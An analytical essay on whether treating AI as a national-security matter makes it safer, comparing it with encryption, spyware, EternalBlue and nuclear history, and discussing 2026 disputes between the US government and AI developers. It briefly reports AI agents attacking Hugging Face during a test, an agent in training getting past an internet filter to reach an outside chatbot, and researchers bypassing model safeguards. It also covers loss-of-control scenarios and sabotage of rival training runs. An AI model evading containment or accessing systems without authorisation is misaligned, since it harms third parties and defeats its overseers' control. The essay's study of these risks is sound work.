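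In cyber security, companies owned most of the systems that attackers targeted, while a few states built the most powerful means of attack. Most researchers attribute the Stuxnet worm, which wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, to the United States and Israel. In AI, companies arguably own the leading capability, so a government that wants it has to buy it, borrow it, regulate its owners or seize it. If so, the lesson that military and intelligence bodies take control may apply less to AI, because they will find it harder to take charge of a technology whose owners can refuse them.

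### Encryption and spyware

The dispute over encryption is a hard case for this claim, because private parties already held what the state wanted to control. Public-key encryption lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. British government mathematicians invented it in the early 1970s and kept it secret, but American academics invented it independently and published it in 1976. After that, the National Security Agency (NSA) could only try to limit how widely people used it.

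In 1993 the Clinton administration offered companies a compromise called the Clipper chip. It would encrypt phone calls with a strong cipher designed by the NSA, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could ask for both halves. Companies did not have to use it. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could get around the government's access. Before a call, the chip checked that the data investigators would need was present, but its 16-bit checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could keep trying fake data until some of it passed. Few private customers bought the chip, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

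Export controls also failed. Prosecutors spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the free encryption program PGP, because copies had spread abroad. MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, which anyone overseas could scan back into a computer. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein persuaded several judges that the controls violated his right to free speech. In 2000 the government dropped most restrictions on exporting commercial encryption.

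This history counts against the hope that private ownership will exempt AI from the state-control lesson. Vermeer's best evidence for that lesson, the weak "export-grade" option, comes from this same dispute, in which the state made users of encryption less secure without owning the technology.

Encryption also escaped control because anyone could copy it, which isn't true of most frontier models. The leading models run in expensive data centres, and their owners rarely release the files, so a government may need to give orders to only a few companies.

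Commercial spyware is a partial exception to the other half of the claim, that states built their own means of attack. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments a program called Pegasus that can take over a phone without its owner noticing. Mexico and other customers bought a capability they could not easily have built. The United States was less dependent on such companies because its agencies had their own tools, and in 2021 the Commerce Department was able to bar American firms from supplying NSO without a licence. Even the FBI sometimes needed outside help, though. In 2016, after Apple refused to write software to open a dead gunman's iPhone, the bureau paid another company for a way in and dropped its court case.

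The narrower claim therefore holds for the leading powers but not for every state. With frontier models, the United States has moved closer to Mexico's position. It can still find another supplier, as the FBI did, unless all the suppliers refuse the same thing.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026 one supplier, Anthropic, did refuse a government demand. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still forbade the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, who runs the Defense Department (renamed the Department of War), told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude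 Supply Label* (2026), a blog report that takes its chronology from a later court opinion.

The department argued that a private vendor should not dictate what the military does with technology it has bought. It could have ended the contract, which was worth up to $200 million. Instead, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth named the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries. In early March, Hegseth formalized the designation under two laws, and his department gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude.

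Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. She accepted four of the company's five claims and found that officials had punished it for criticising them in public, writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that officials had also behaved inconsistently. Days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed forcing it to supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The government had also continued to discuss using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work.

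On 25 September an appeal court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the outcome depended on the wording of the two laws. The majority did not dispute that the law in the California case required a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. It held that the federal purchasing law required only a reasonable fear. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms. The department feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the purchasing law also required malicious intent.

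The two courts also considered different ways Anthropic might interfere. Lin found that the company had no secret access to models already running in national security systems. The Washington majority worried about what the company might build into a model beforehand. Both can be right, because an AI developer, unlike a rifle maker, trains its product to refuse some requests before delivering it. By the majority's reasoning, any developer that does this may be a supply chain risk, however good its intentions. Anthropic objected in its petition for a rehearing that this gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

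The administration opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Other federal agencies can still use Claude under that ruling.

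Using a law against sabotage to blacklist an American company breaks with normal rules more clearly than anything in American cyber policy before 2003. It nearly meets the stricter standard for a successful securitization, but the courts, an important part of the audience, accepted it only in part. Anthropic could refuse to change Claude because it owned the model, and the government could not force it to, at least without trying the Defense Production Act. But the government could make refusal expensive, and other developers will have noticed.

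### A voluntary review and a compulsory shutdown

The White House's first approach to the developers was an executive order, drafted in May, that asked them to give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 90 days. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the texts by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks telephoned to argue that the delay from early access would help China, according to Buntz (2026), *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*. The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

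The full order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is narrower than many summaries suggest. The 30 days end when a developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order does not address misalignment. Developers take part voluntarily, and under section 3(c) the review scheme cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

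The order supports both sides of the argument about state control. Three men with AI interests appear to have got the review cut by two thirds with a few phone calls, which would have been an unusual way to settle an intelligence agency's powers in the 1990s. But the NSA still gained a formal role in judging commercial products before their release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary in form but building "significant institutional architecture". By mid-October the administration had still not published the detailed framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system.

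On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed an actual licence requirement. Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, anywhere. Fortune (2026) reported that the rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. It restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June.

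Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury Secretary about it. It is unclear whether anyone independent checked the finding. Rasser (2026) objects in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government took one company's word over another's. He argues that it had no trusted procedure for testing the finding or choosing a proportionate response, though he doesn't claim that the finding was false. Amazon had mixed interests, since it both invests in Anthropic and sells AI models of its own.

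Lutnick's letter did not technically break the June order, because Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorizes, and officials kept the powers they already had under other laws. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without public consultation. According to Lawfare, it had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. It is uncertain whether export law reaches this far. When a foreigner sends a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether the company has exported anything. An Anthropic customer challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

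Private ownership offered less protection in practice in 2026 than it had to the cryptographers of the 1990s, because Anthropic controlled the only legitimate access to its models. In the 1990s the government had clear legal authority over encryption exports but could not stop people from copying encryption software. In 2026 its authority was doubtful, yet a single letter led to a worldwide shutdown of the models within hours. The letter cited national security but came from an economic department, which was not one of the bodies in the state-control lesson.

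### Equity stakes, the accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 5 June Trump signed a second directive, on giving soldiers and intelligence officers advanced AI. The same day he told reporters that his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake. Senior officials had reportedly held preliminary talks with companies about buying shares. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed going much further, with a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in shares, on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In July *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake. None of these reports describes a completed purchase.

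A 5 per cent stake would give the government very little formal control but a financial interest in the company's success, which may be why a company would offer one. The idea has little to do with security. Trump called it "a partnership with the American public", and Sanders argued that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity. Both were discussing the distribution of wealth, which in the terms of securitization theory is a matter for ordinary politics.

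Security concerns returned with the accord of 29 September, which six companies signed: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make their promises of controls and audits legally binding, but it had not done so when officials and companies met on 3 December. By the end of the year each company is to announce how it will check the alignment of its models, so that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (CNA). That wording nearly describes what happened at Hugging Face. The commitment fills a gap that the June order had left, but the government assigned the checking to the companies that own the models.

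Officials at the same meeting repeated their assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In the 1970s the NSA worried about academics catching up with it in making codes, whereas by 2026 the government was reassuring the public about companies' findings.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said the force would keep America ahead in superintelligence, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz). The force must also plan for what the administration calls "SI-enabled threats" (quoted in Mint, *How to ensure that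 AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*).

The choice of the head of the intelligence services to lead the Force fits what the state-control lesson would predict. But it is weaker evidence for that lesson than it looks, because the Force's known dealings with the companies have so far concerned timetables for the companies' own controls. The Force has a broad mandate and an intelligence chief, so its role could still change after a serious incident.

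### What the European Union can require

The European Union has few leading AI developers and mostly regulates companies based elsewhere. Its AI Act has set rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

| | United States in 2026 | European Union since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified NSA threshold | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk" |
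| Access for officials | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before release to other partners | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, if necessary with access to its source code |
| Power to stop a model | None designed for the purpose; Commerce used export controls in June | The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Penalty for refusing | None under the June order | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

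Legislators agreed on these powers before any emergency, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. This is the politics of risk described earlier, and it shows that a government has options between trusting the owners and taking their property. However, the law has a large gap because it does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It would therefore not have settled the argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

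The Commission can remove a model only from the European market, whereas Lutnick's letter took two models away from everyone. The Commission has also had its powers for just a few months, and nobody yet knows how it would use them against an American company that has the American president's support.

### The companies' own pauses

The companies themselves took some of the most drastic measures of 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its newest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

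OpenAI halted some work again after an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run, then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident of having better safeguards. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Work seems to have resumed fairly quickly, since AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December.

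Companies had also acted on their own initiative in cyber security. In 2007 an Estonian bank closed its online services for an hour, and it didn't need a minister's permission to do so. But the bank was protecting itself from outsiders, while OpenAI and Anthropic stopped making their own products because those products might harm other people.

Securitization theory has some difficulty with companies that pause their own training. Buzan and Wæver let anyone be a securitizing actor, but only a state can take the usual exceptional measures, such as suspending rights or going to war. Pausing breaks no rule that binds the company, so by the stricter standard of 1998 the pauses were not exceptional, even though they may have cost more than many government strategies.

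Securitization theory could still apply inside the company, with the researchers who raise the alarm as the securitizing actors and their managers as the audience. The definition allows this, but in the theory the audience matters partly because its consent limits what the actor can do. Here the people who accept the claim also own the technology and decide when the emergency ends, so outsiders could not demand a longer pause or object to a short one.

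The July employees' letter said that no company could slow down alone. The pauses do not refute this, because they lasted only weeks and OpenAI's competitors could expect it to come back. But they show that a company will give up some time when its own systems alarm it. Sacks told the companies to do this, and his advice works as long as the owner bears enough of the harm and heeds early warnings, which OpenAI failed to do before July.

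### Arguments about state control

Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the R Street Institute in June, opposes both "hard" nationalization, or outright ownership, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. Thierer argues that both rest on the idea that AI is too important for competitive markets. In his view, markets reveal which products work because many firms try different things, whereas officials who own part of the industry would have to choose the winners. This is a good argument about innovation, but competition does not by itself protect third parties such as Hugging Face, which was not a customer of the agents that broke into it. Thierer leaves room for generally applicable regulation, so he may be closer to supporters of ordinary safety rules than his title suggests.

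Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the government to take the frontier AI companies and pay their owners nothing. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he says that a few "oligarchs" hold a weapon of mass destruction and that the people have to win what he calls a sovereignty question. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, which lets a president prioritize government orders and direct materials, but that is much less than taking ownership of a company. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, and the Constitution requires compensation when the state takes private property.

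Ackerman complains that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, but his nationalization plan could complete that process. The government that would have taken over Anthropic in 2026 had just blacklisted the company for forbidding mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Congress wanted public ownership, it would need to decide who may use the models and for what, and those rules would matter more than who owned the company.

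Kalash thinks that nationalization has already begun, through subsidies, export controls, government contracts and small stakes. He would accept public ownership of 1, 2 or 5 per cent of a company, held by a separate fund with no special powers over it. His main worry is that a government can't credibly be shareholder, customer and regulator at once. He would therefore forbid any immunity from competition law, product liability or safety rules, and any automatic rescue if the company failed. These conditions are sensible, but they guard against a government that favours a company too much, and a government can also harm one, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic when it was a customer and owned no shares.

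Foreign customers might also object to a state stake. The AI critic Gary Marcus, whom Buntz quotes, compares this reaction to Americans' distrust of the Chinese company Huawei. The June shutdown had already given foreign customers a reason to worry about depending on American models, whoever owned them.

Others would leave the companies in private hands and define the state's role more clearly. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency that has emergency powers designed for AI and is protected from both the industry and the White House. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in November, proposes that federal bodies set hazard levels, as they do for nuclear facilities, and place independent examiners inside the companies. Either plan would have required someone other than Amazon to check Amazon's claim before Commerce sent its letter.

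*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) starts from the danger of losing what the companies own, and argues that Washington must treat the security of the leading laboratories as its own responsibility rather than as a private business decision. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* makes a similar case, and cites estimates that Chinese systems are only 7 to 10 months behind. A spy could erase that lead by stealing one unreleased model.

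This would reverse the arrangement of 2003, when the government left owners to protect their own networks and promised to stay out. That arrangement made more sense when a break-in mainly hurt the owner and its customers. The theft of a frontier model could hurt people who have no dealings with the company, and the company has no commercial reason to spend enough on preventing that. The NSA is one of the few agencies with the skill to protect these models, but it would need access to them. It already sets the threshold for review under the June order, and the encryption dispute gives companies good reason to ask what else it would do with that access.

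## Whether the capabilities states want to control are themselves the danger

In the encryption dispute, the NSA wanted other people's encryption to stay weak enough for it to break, but its own codes posed no danger to it. A misaligned frontier model, by contrast, could harm the government that controls it as well as that government's enemies. Treating AI as a matter of national security could therefore make a country less safe, even if every official involved meant well.

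The argument has four premises.

1. A government that treats AI as a matter of national survival will try to obtain the most capable systems before its rivals do.
2. Such a system is useful only if somebody builds it and runs it.
3. A misaligned system is dangerous whoever runs it.
4. A government in a hurry takes less care to find and correct misalignment.
5. Therefore national securitization can increase the danger from AI.

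Whether securitization increases the danger officials name depends on which danger they name. A politician who warns that AI may escape human control, and then hurries to build it, increases that danger. One who warns of a Chinese victory, as Trump did in September, may reduce that danger by hurrying to build AI, while increasing another. A race can still bring about a Chinese victory if China sees the American effort and speeds up, but that is the ordinary security dilemma, which applies equally to battleships and has nothing to do with misalignment.

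### EternalBlue and the cyber-security dilemma

Cyber security had this problem too. The NSA kept a flaw in Windows file-sharing software secret so that it could break into foreign computers. Officials told *The Washington Post* that the agency used EternalBlue, its tool for exploiting the flaw, for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

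On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files, demanded payment and spread between machines using EternalBlue, a tool built by American intelligence. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England. In June a more destructive program called NotPetya used the same tool. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, so by their account two hostile states had used an American tool against America's allies and companies.

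Myriam Dunn Cavelty, a Swiss scholar of security politics, described the underlying conflict in *Breaking the Cyber-Security Dilemma* (2014). The usual security dilemma is between states. Dunn Cavelty argued that when states use computer networks for war and surveillance, they make individual people less secure, including their own citizens. Everybody uses the same software, so an agency that leaves a hole in Windows open to use against foreigners leaves its own citizens exposed too. She wanted governments to reduce vulnerabilities of every kind and to protect privacy and personal data.

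The case for keeping a flaw secret depends partly on how likely others are to find it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 exploits in 2017 and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of such flaws in a year. At that rate, outsiders would find only about a quarter of them in five years, so an agency could reasonably think that secrecy does the public little harm. Other researchers put the rate much higher. But this calculation leaves out theft. Thieves took the finished tool for exploiting the Windows flaw, so nobody had to rediscover the flaw itself.

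### Stored exploits and running models

The NSA could have ended the danger from EternalBlue at any time by telling Microsoft about the flaw, though it would have lost a useful tool. WannaCry spread two months after the patch came out because many owners had not installed it, but a patched computer was safe from EternalBlue for good. Governments have no equivalent remedy for a misaligned AI system. A developer that notices the problem can retrain its own model, but it cannot send other people a patch that protects them from that model.

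A stored exploit does nothing by itself, and neither do the files of a trained model. Somebody had to steal EternalBlue, and somebody else had to build it into a worm. The important difference is how the owner benefits. An exploit can be valuable to an agency that doesn't use it for years, and when the agency does use it, people choose the target. An AI system is valuable because it runs, often for hours, with accounts, tools and some freedom to choose its own methods. It can also cause harm before anyone puts it to work. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the agent that got past an internet filter in September was still in training.

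Cyber weapons have also escaped their users' control. Stuxnet spread to many thousands of computers outside the Iranian plant it was meant for. But it was designed to sabotage only a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, and it did little harm elsewhere. It could not devise another route when the first one failed. An AI agent therefore differs from such a program in degree, and the difference grows as agents get better at finding their own routes.

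### Whether a security framing leads to a race

Some security bodies have said openly that they want their country to get the most capable systems first. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made 32 recommendations, and the first was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China, and its twelve members approved the report unanimously. They proposed two measures for the program, neither of which concerns safety. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of a manufacturer's queue.

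The commission can only advise, and two years later private companies, which had started without a security argument, still led frontier development in the United States. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang observed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that companies were already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects". No government had asked for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. If companies will build the most capable systems anyway, national securitization is responsible only for the speed and risk it adds.

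A security framing can also lead a state to give up a weapon. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first dismantled these programmes for national security reasons and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. But the United States also had nuclear weapons and could do without biological ones. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and secretly expanded its own programme. AI looks like a harder case, because armies want many of the abilities that make it dangerous. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep to a voluntary moratorium.

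The first premise is therefore true as a tendency, and most plausible where a technology promises a large military advantage. The fourth premise also requires that officials in a race will accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Before the first atomic test, some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million, and the calculated chance was lower. Hendrycks and colleagues think that officials in an AI race could tolerate a risk of more than one in ten if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

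Officials who choose to race need not be reckless. Suppose that racing raises a government's chance of losing control of its system by 10 percentage points and lowers its rival's chance of winning by 30. Racing will look worthwhile to any government that considers defeat more than a third as bad as losing control. If the rival reasons the same way and races too, the 30-point reduction may disappear while the added danger remains, and two projects could now go wrong. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 19 per cent.

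### Why great powers put the nation first

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, tried to explain in his dissertation why governments so often choose this way when a danger threatens all of them. A memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reprints the dissertation's abstract. No world government can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so macrosecuritization depends on agreement among the great powers. People who want these powers to protect humanity compete with people who want each power to protect itself. Sears argues that macrosecuritization fails when the powers fear a rival more than the common danger.

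He thought three conditions influence which side wins: the stability of the distribution of power between states, the domestic influence and interests of the people raising the alarm, and political leaders' beliefs about the threat. His case studies were the attempt from 1942 to 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. In 2026 at least two conditions favoured national securitization. American politicians saw China as catching up, and the president cared more about winning than about the developers' warnings.

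Three cases are not many, and one of them is still going on. Sears also counts a macrosecuritization as failed if it does not lead states to reduce or remove the danger sufficiently, so the danger persists after a failure by definition. The claim that national securitization caused the failure needs evidence. In the atomic case, another plausible cause is a conflict of interest that existed however anybody described it. The United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union did not want to give up building one before the Americans gave up theirs.

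Uchaev and Kvartalnov give a different explanation in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. They studied the atomic negotiations of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992, and argue that policymakers in a system of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, meaning that they treat them as a permanent feature of the world. If they are right, removing the rivalry might not be enough, because leaders could still see no reason to act this year rather than next.

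In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) reply to an article in which Sears proposed making humanity's survival the central aim of security policy. They worry that this would extend the habits of national security to the whole planet. Somebody would have to decide what humanity needs, and a powerful state could present its own interests as everyone's. They also object to treating distant risks as immediate threats, because governments could then justify emergency measures against anything that might one day contribute to a catastrophe. Their example is a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which they read as leading to global surveillance.

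This is a good reason to ask who would hold the new powers, but it doesn't make the national version safer. A state that monitors the world's data centres could abuse its position, and so could a state that wins a race to build the AI systems inside them.

### Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

Sears's account closely fits Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, or AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, and writes that it is "a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He uses the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" six times. Of his seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to everyone. Word counts are crude evidence, but his recommendations support the same reading. He wants a government effort he calls "the Project",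 and he dismisses proposals for a pause as "clearly not the way".

An essay like this can help create the race it predicts. If American officials become convinced that national survival depends on coming first, they will race even when nobody is close behind, and Chinese officials will draw their own conclusions. Aschenbrenner's argument against a pause is also in tension with his view of the cost. If only a vast state project could build superintelligence, governments could delay it by not funding the project. He could reply that companies have been willing to pay a great deal themselves.

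He does answer the worry about haste. He believes researchers can solve the alignment problem if they have time at the critical moment. A country that leads by one or two years could spend an extra six months on it, but a lead of one or two months would be too short. On this view, moving fast now allows caution later, so the fourth premise is false for any country that is far enough ahead.

That is possible, but a government would have to stop treating AI as a race while it is winning. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. By the end of 1944 its leaders had good evidence that Germany had no bomb, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" that turned out to favour the United States. Security bodies find it hard to notice that they are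 ahead, and even harder to relax once they do. The six months would also be useful only if researchers could solve alignment in roughly that time, and nobody knows whether they can.

Aschenbrenner's supporters also argue that officials who ignore appeals to humanity may listen to a warning about national security, so the choice may be between a national framing and none. The events of 2026 give this some support. Trump put the race with China first, yet his administration still agreed to the incident channel with Beijing and the safety accord with American companies. But neither agreement limits what anyone may build.

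### Deterrence by sabotage

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. If other governments believed this, they would have a strong reason to attack a project to build it before the project succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues base a strategy on that reason, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each great power would watch its rivals' AI projects and be ready to sabotage any that seemed to be making a bid for dominance. The sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run and escalate, if necessary, to strikes on data centres. They expect this threat to deter any state from making such a bid.

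Hendrycks and colleagues consider AI a national security matter, yet they reject the commission's Manhattan-style project. Satellites could easily find its facility, an enemy could attack it, and many of the top researchers it would need are Chinese citizens. China would not wait to learn whether the Americans had built a superintelligence or lost control of one, since either outcome could threaten its survival. Treating AI as a security matter therefore doesn't have to lead to a race for the most capable system, which counts against the first premise. But they also advise states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and to compete in AI generally, so they would restrain the race only near its end.

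The strategy has difficulties, some of which its proponents acknowledge. States would have to monitor each other's projects, agree roughly on what counts as a bid for dominance, and signal clearly when a rival was approaching it. Progress may come from better methods, which satellites cannot detect. Governments would also want highly capable AI to carry out the espionage and sabotage, which gives them a new reason to build it. If a training run failed because of an engineer's mistake, the government might blame a rival for sabotage. The threat of sabotage, like a fine on a developer, has to work before a system escapes human control.

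### The nuclear precedent

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article on the history of the atomic bomb, explains why deterrence of this kind might not be reassuring even if it worked for decades. When scientists invented the bomb, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. President Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, states had built armies, alliances and budgets around the weapon. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to control before anyone understands its effects.

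Many people also believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but would make the next one far worse. If deterrence had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, a leader in office for four years would face a risk of about 4 per cent, while the risk over a century would be about 63 per cent. Each government therefore has some reason to keep the weapons and leave the problem to its successors. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said that nuclear war might well kill them, yet few named it among their country's most important problems.

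AI could follow the same path if an army came to depend on it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as a loss of control without any rebellion, in which officials hand AI one decision after another because a force without AI would lose to one with it. The dependence was not very deep in March 2026, when the Pentagon could tell its staff to remove Claude within months. If a similar order became impossible to carry out, that would be a worrying sign.

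Nuclear danger lasts as long as the weapons do, whereas some people expect the danger from AI to end once researchers have solved alignment. If they are right, the nuclear case is a poor guide to AI risk in the long run. But alignment may need constant work as systems change, much as public health does, and the yearly risk would then accumulate as it does with nuclear weapons.

### National measures that protect everyone

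Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found both national and global framings in their corpus, but argue that the choice between them matters less than the measures a government takes. Some national measures also protect other countries. A government afraid of biological attack might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten checks on orders for dangerous DNA. A government afraid of Chinese spies might require companies to protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Even if its only aim were to stay ahead of China, that protection would also keep the model from criminals and terrorists.

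They also recognise that national measures can make the world less safe. Governments may turn AI into a weapon, spend more and more on a race, or bomb a rival's data centres to stop it gaining an unbeatable lead.

EternalBlue suggests a way to tell the two groups apart. Telling Microsoft about the flaw protected everyone, whereas keeping the tool protected at most the agency's own country. Similarly, measures that stop a dangerous capability from reaching more people tend to help everyone, while measures that create more of it, or create it sooner, expose more people to the risk. Protecting weights belongs in the first group and the commission's DX rating in the second.

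The division is not perfect. Better security makes a lead more valuable, and a government with a secure lead might use it for safety, as Aschenbrenner hopes, or to keep advancing capabilities. Secrecy can also keep out independent researchers who might notice that a model is misaligned. Protecting weights mainly reduces misuse and does very little about a model that misbehaves on its developers' own secured systems.

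### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful test of the argument because defenders, governments and criminals would all like to use the same cyber capability. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber security, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September it gave Astra that rating, which none of its earlier models had received. The 2025 version of the framework reserves the level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model rated "High", the level below, but for a "Critical" model it must also have them during development. OpenAI thus in effect accepts that such a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it.

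Two days later, OpenAI began to release a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers received access to Astra's full abilities, though OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders. How much such restrictions help depends on the source of the danger.

| Source of danger | What could happen | Whether restricted access helps |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A state uses the model, exactly as it intends, to cripple a rival's power grid, or the rival strikes first because it fears this | Only if the rival trusts whoever has access |
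| Misuse | A criminal uses the model to rob a bank | Yes, as long as nobody steals the model or gets round its safeguards |
| Misalignment | The model attacks a system that nobody told it to attack | Only a little, because trusted users face the same danger |

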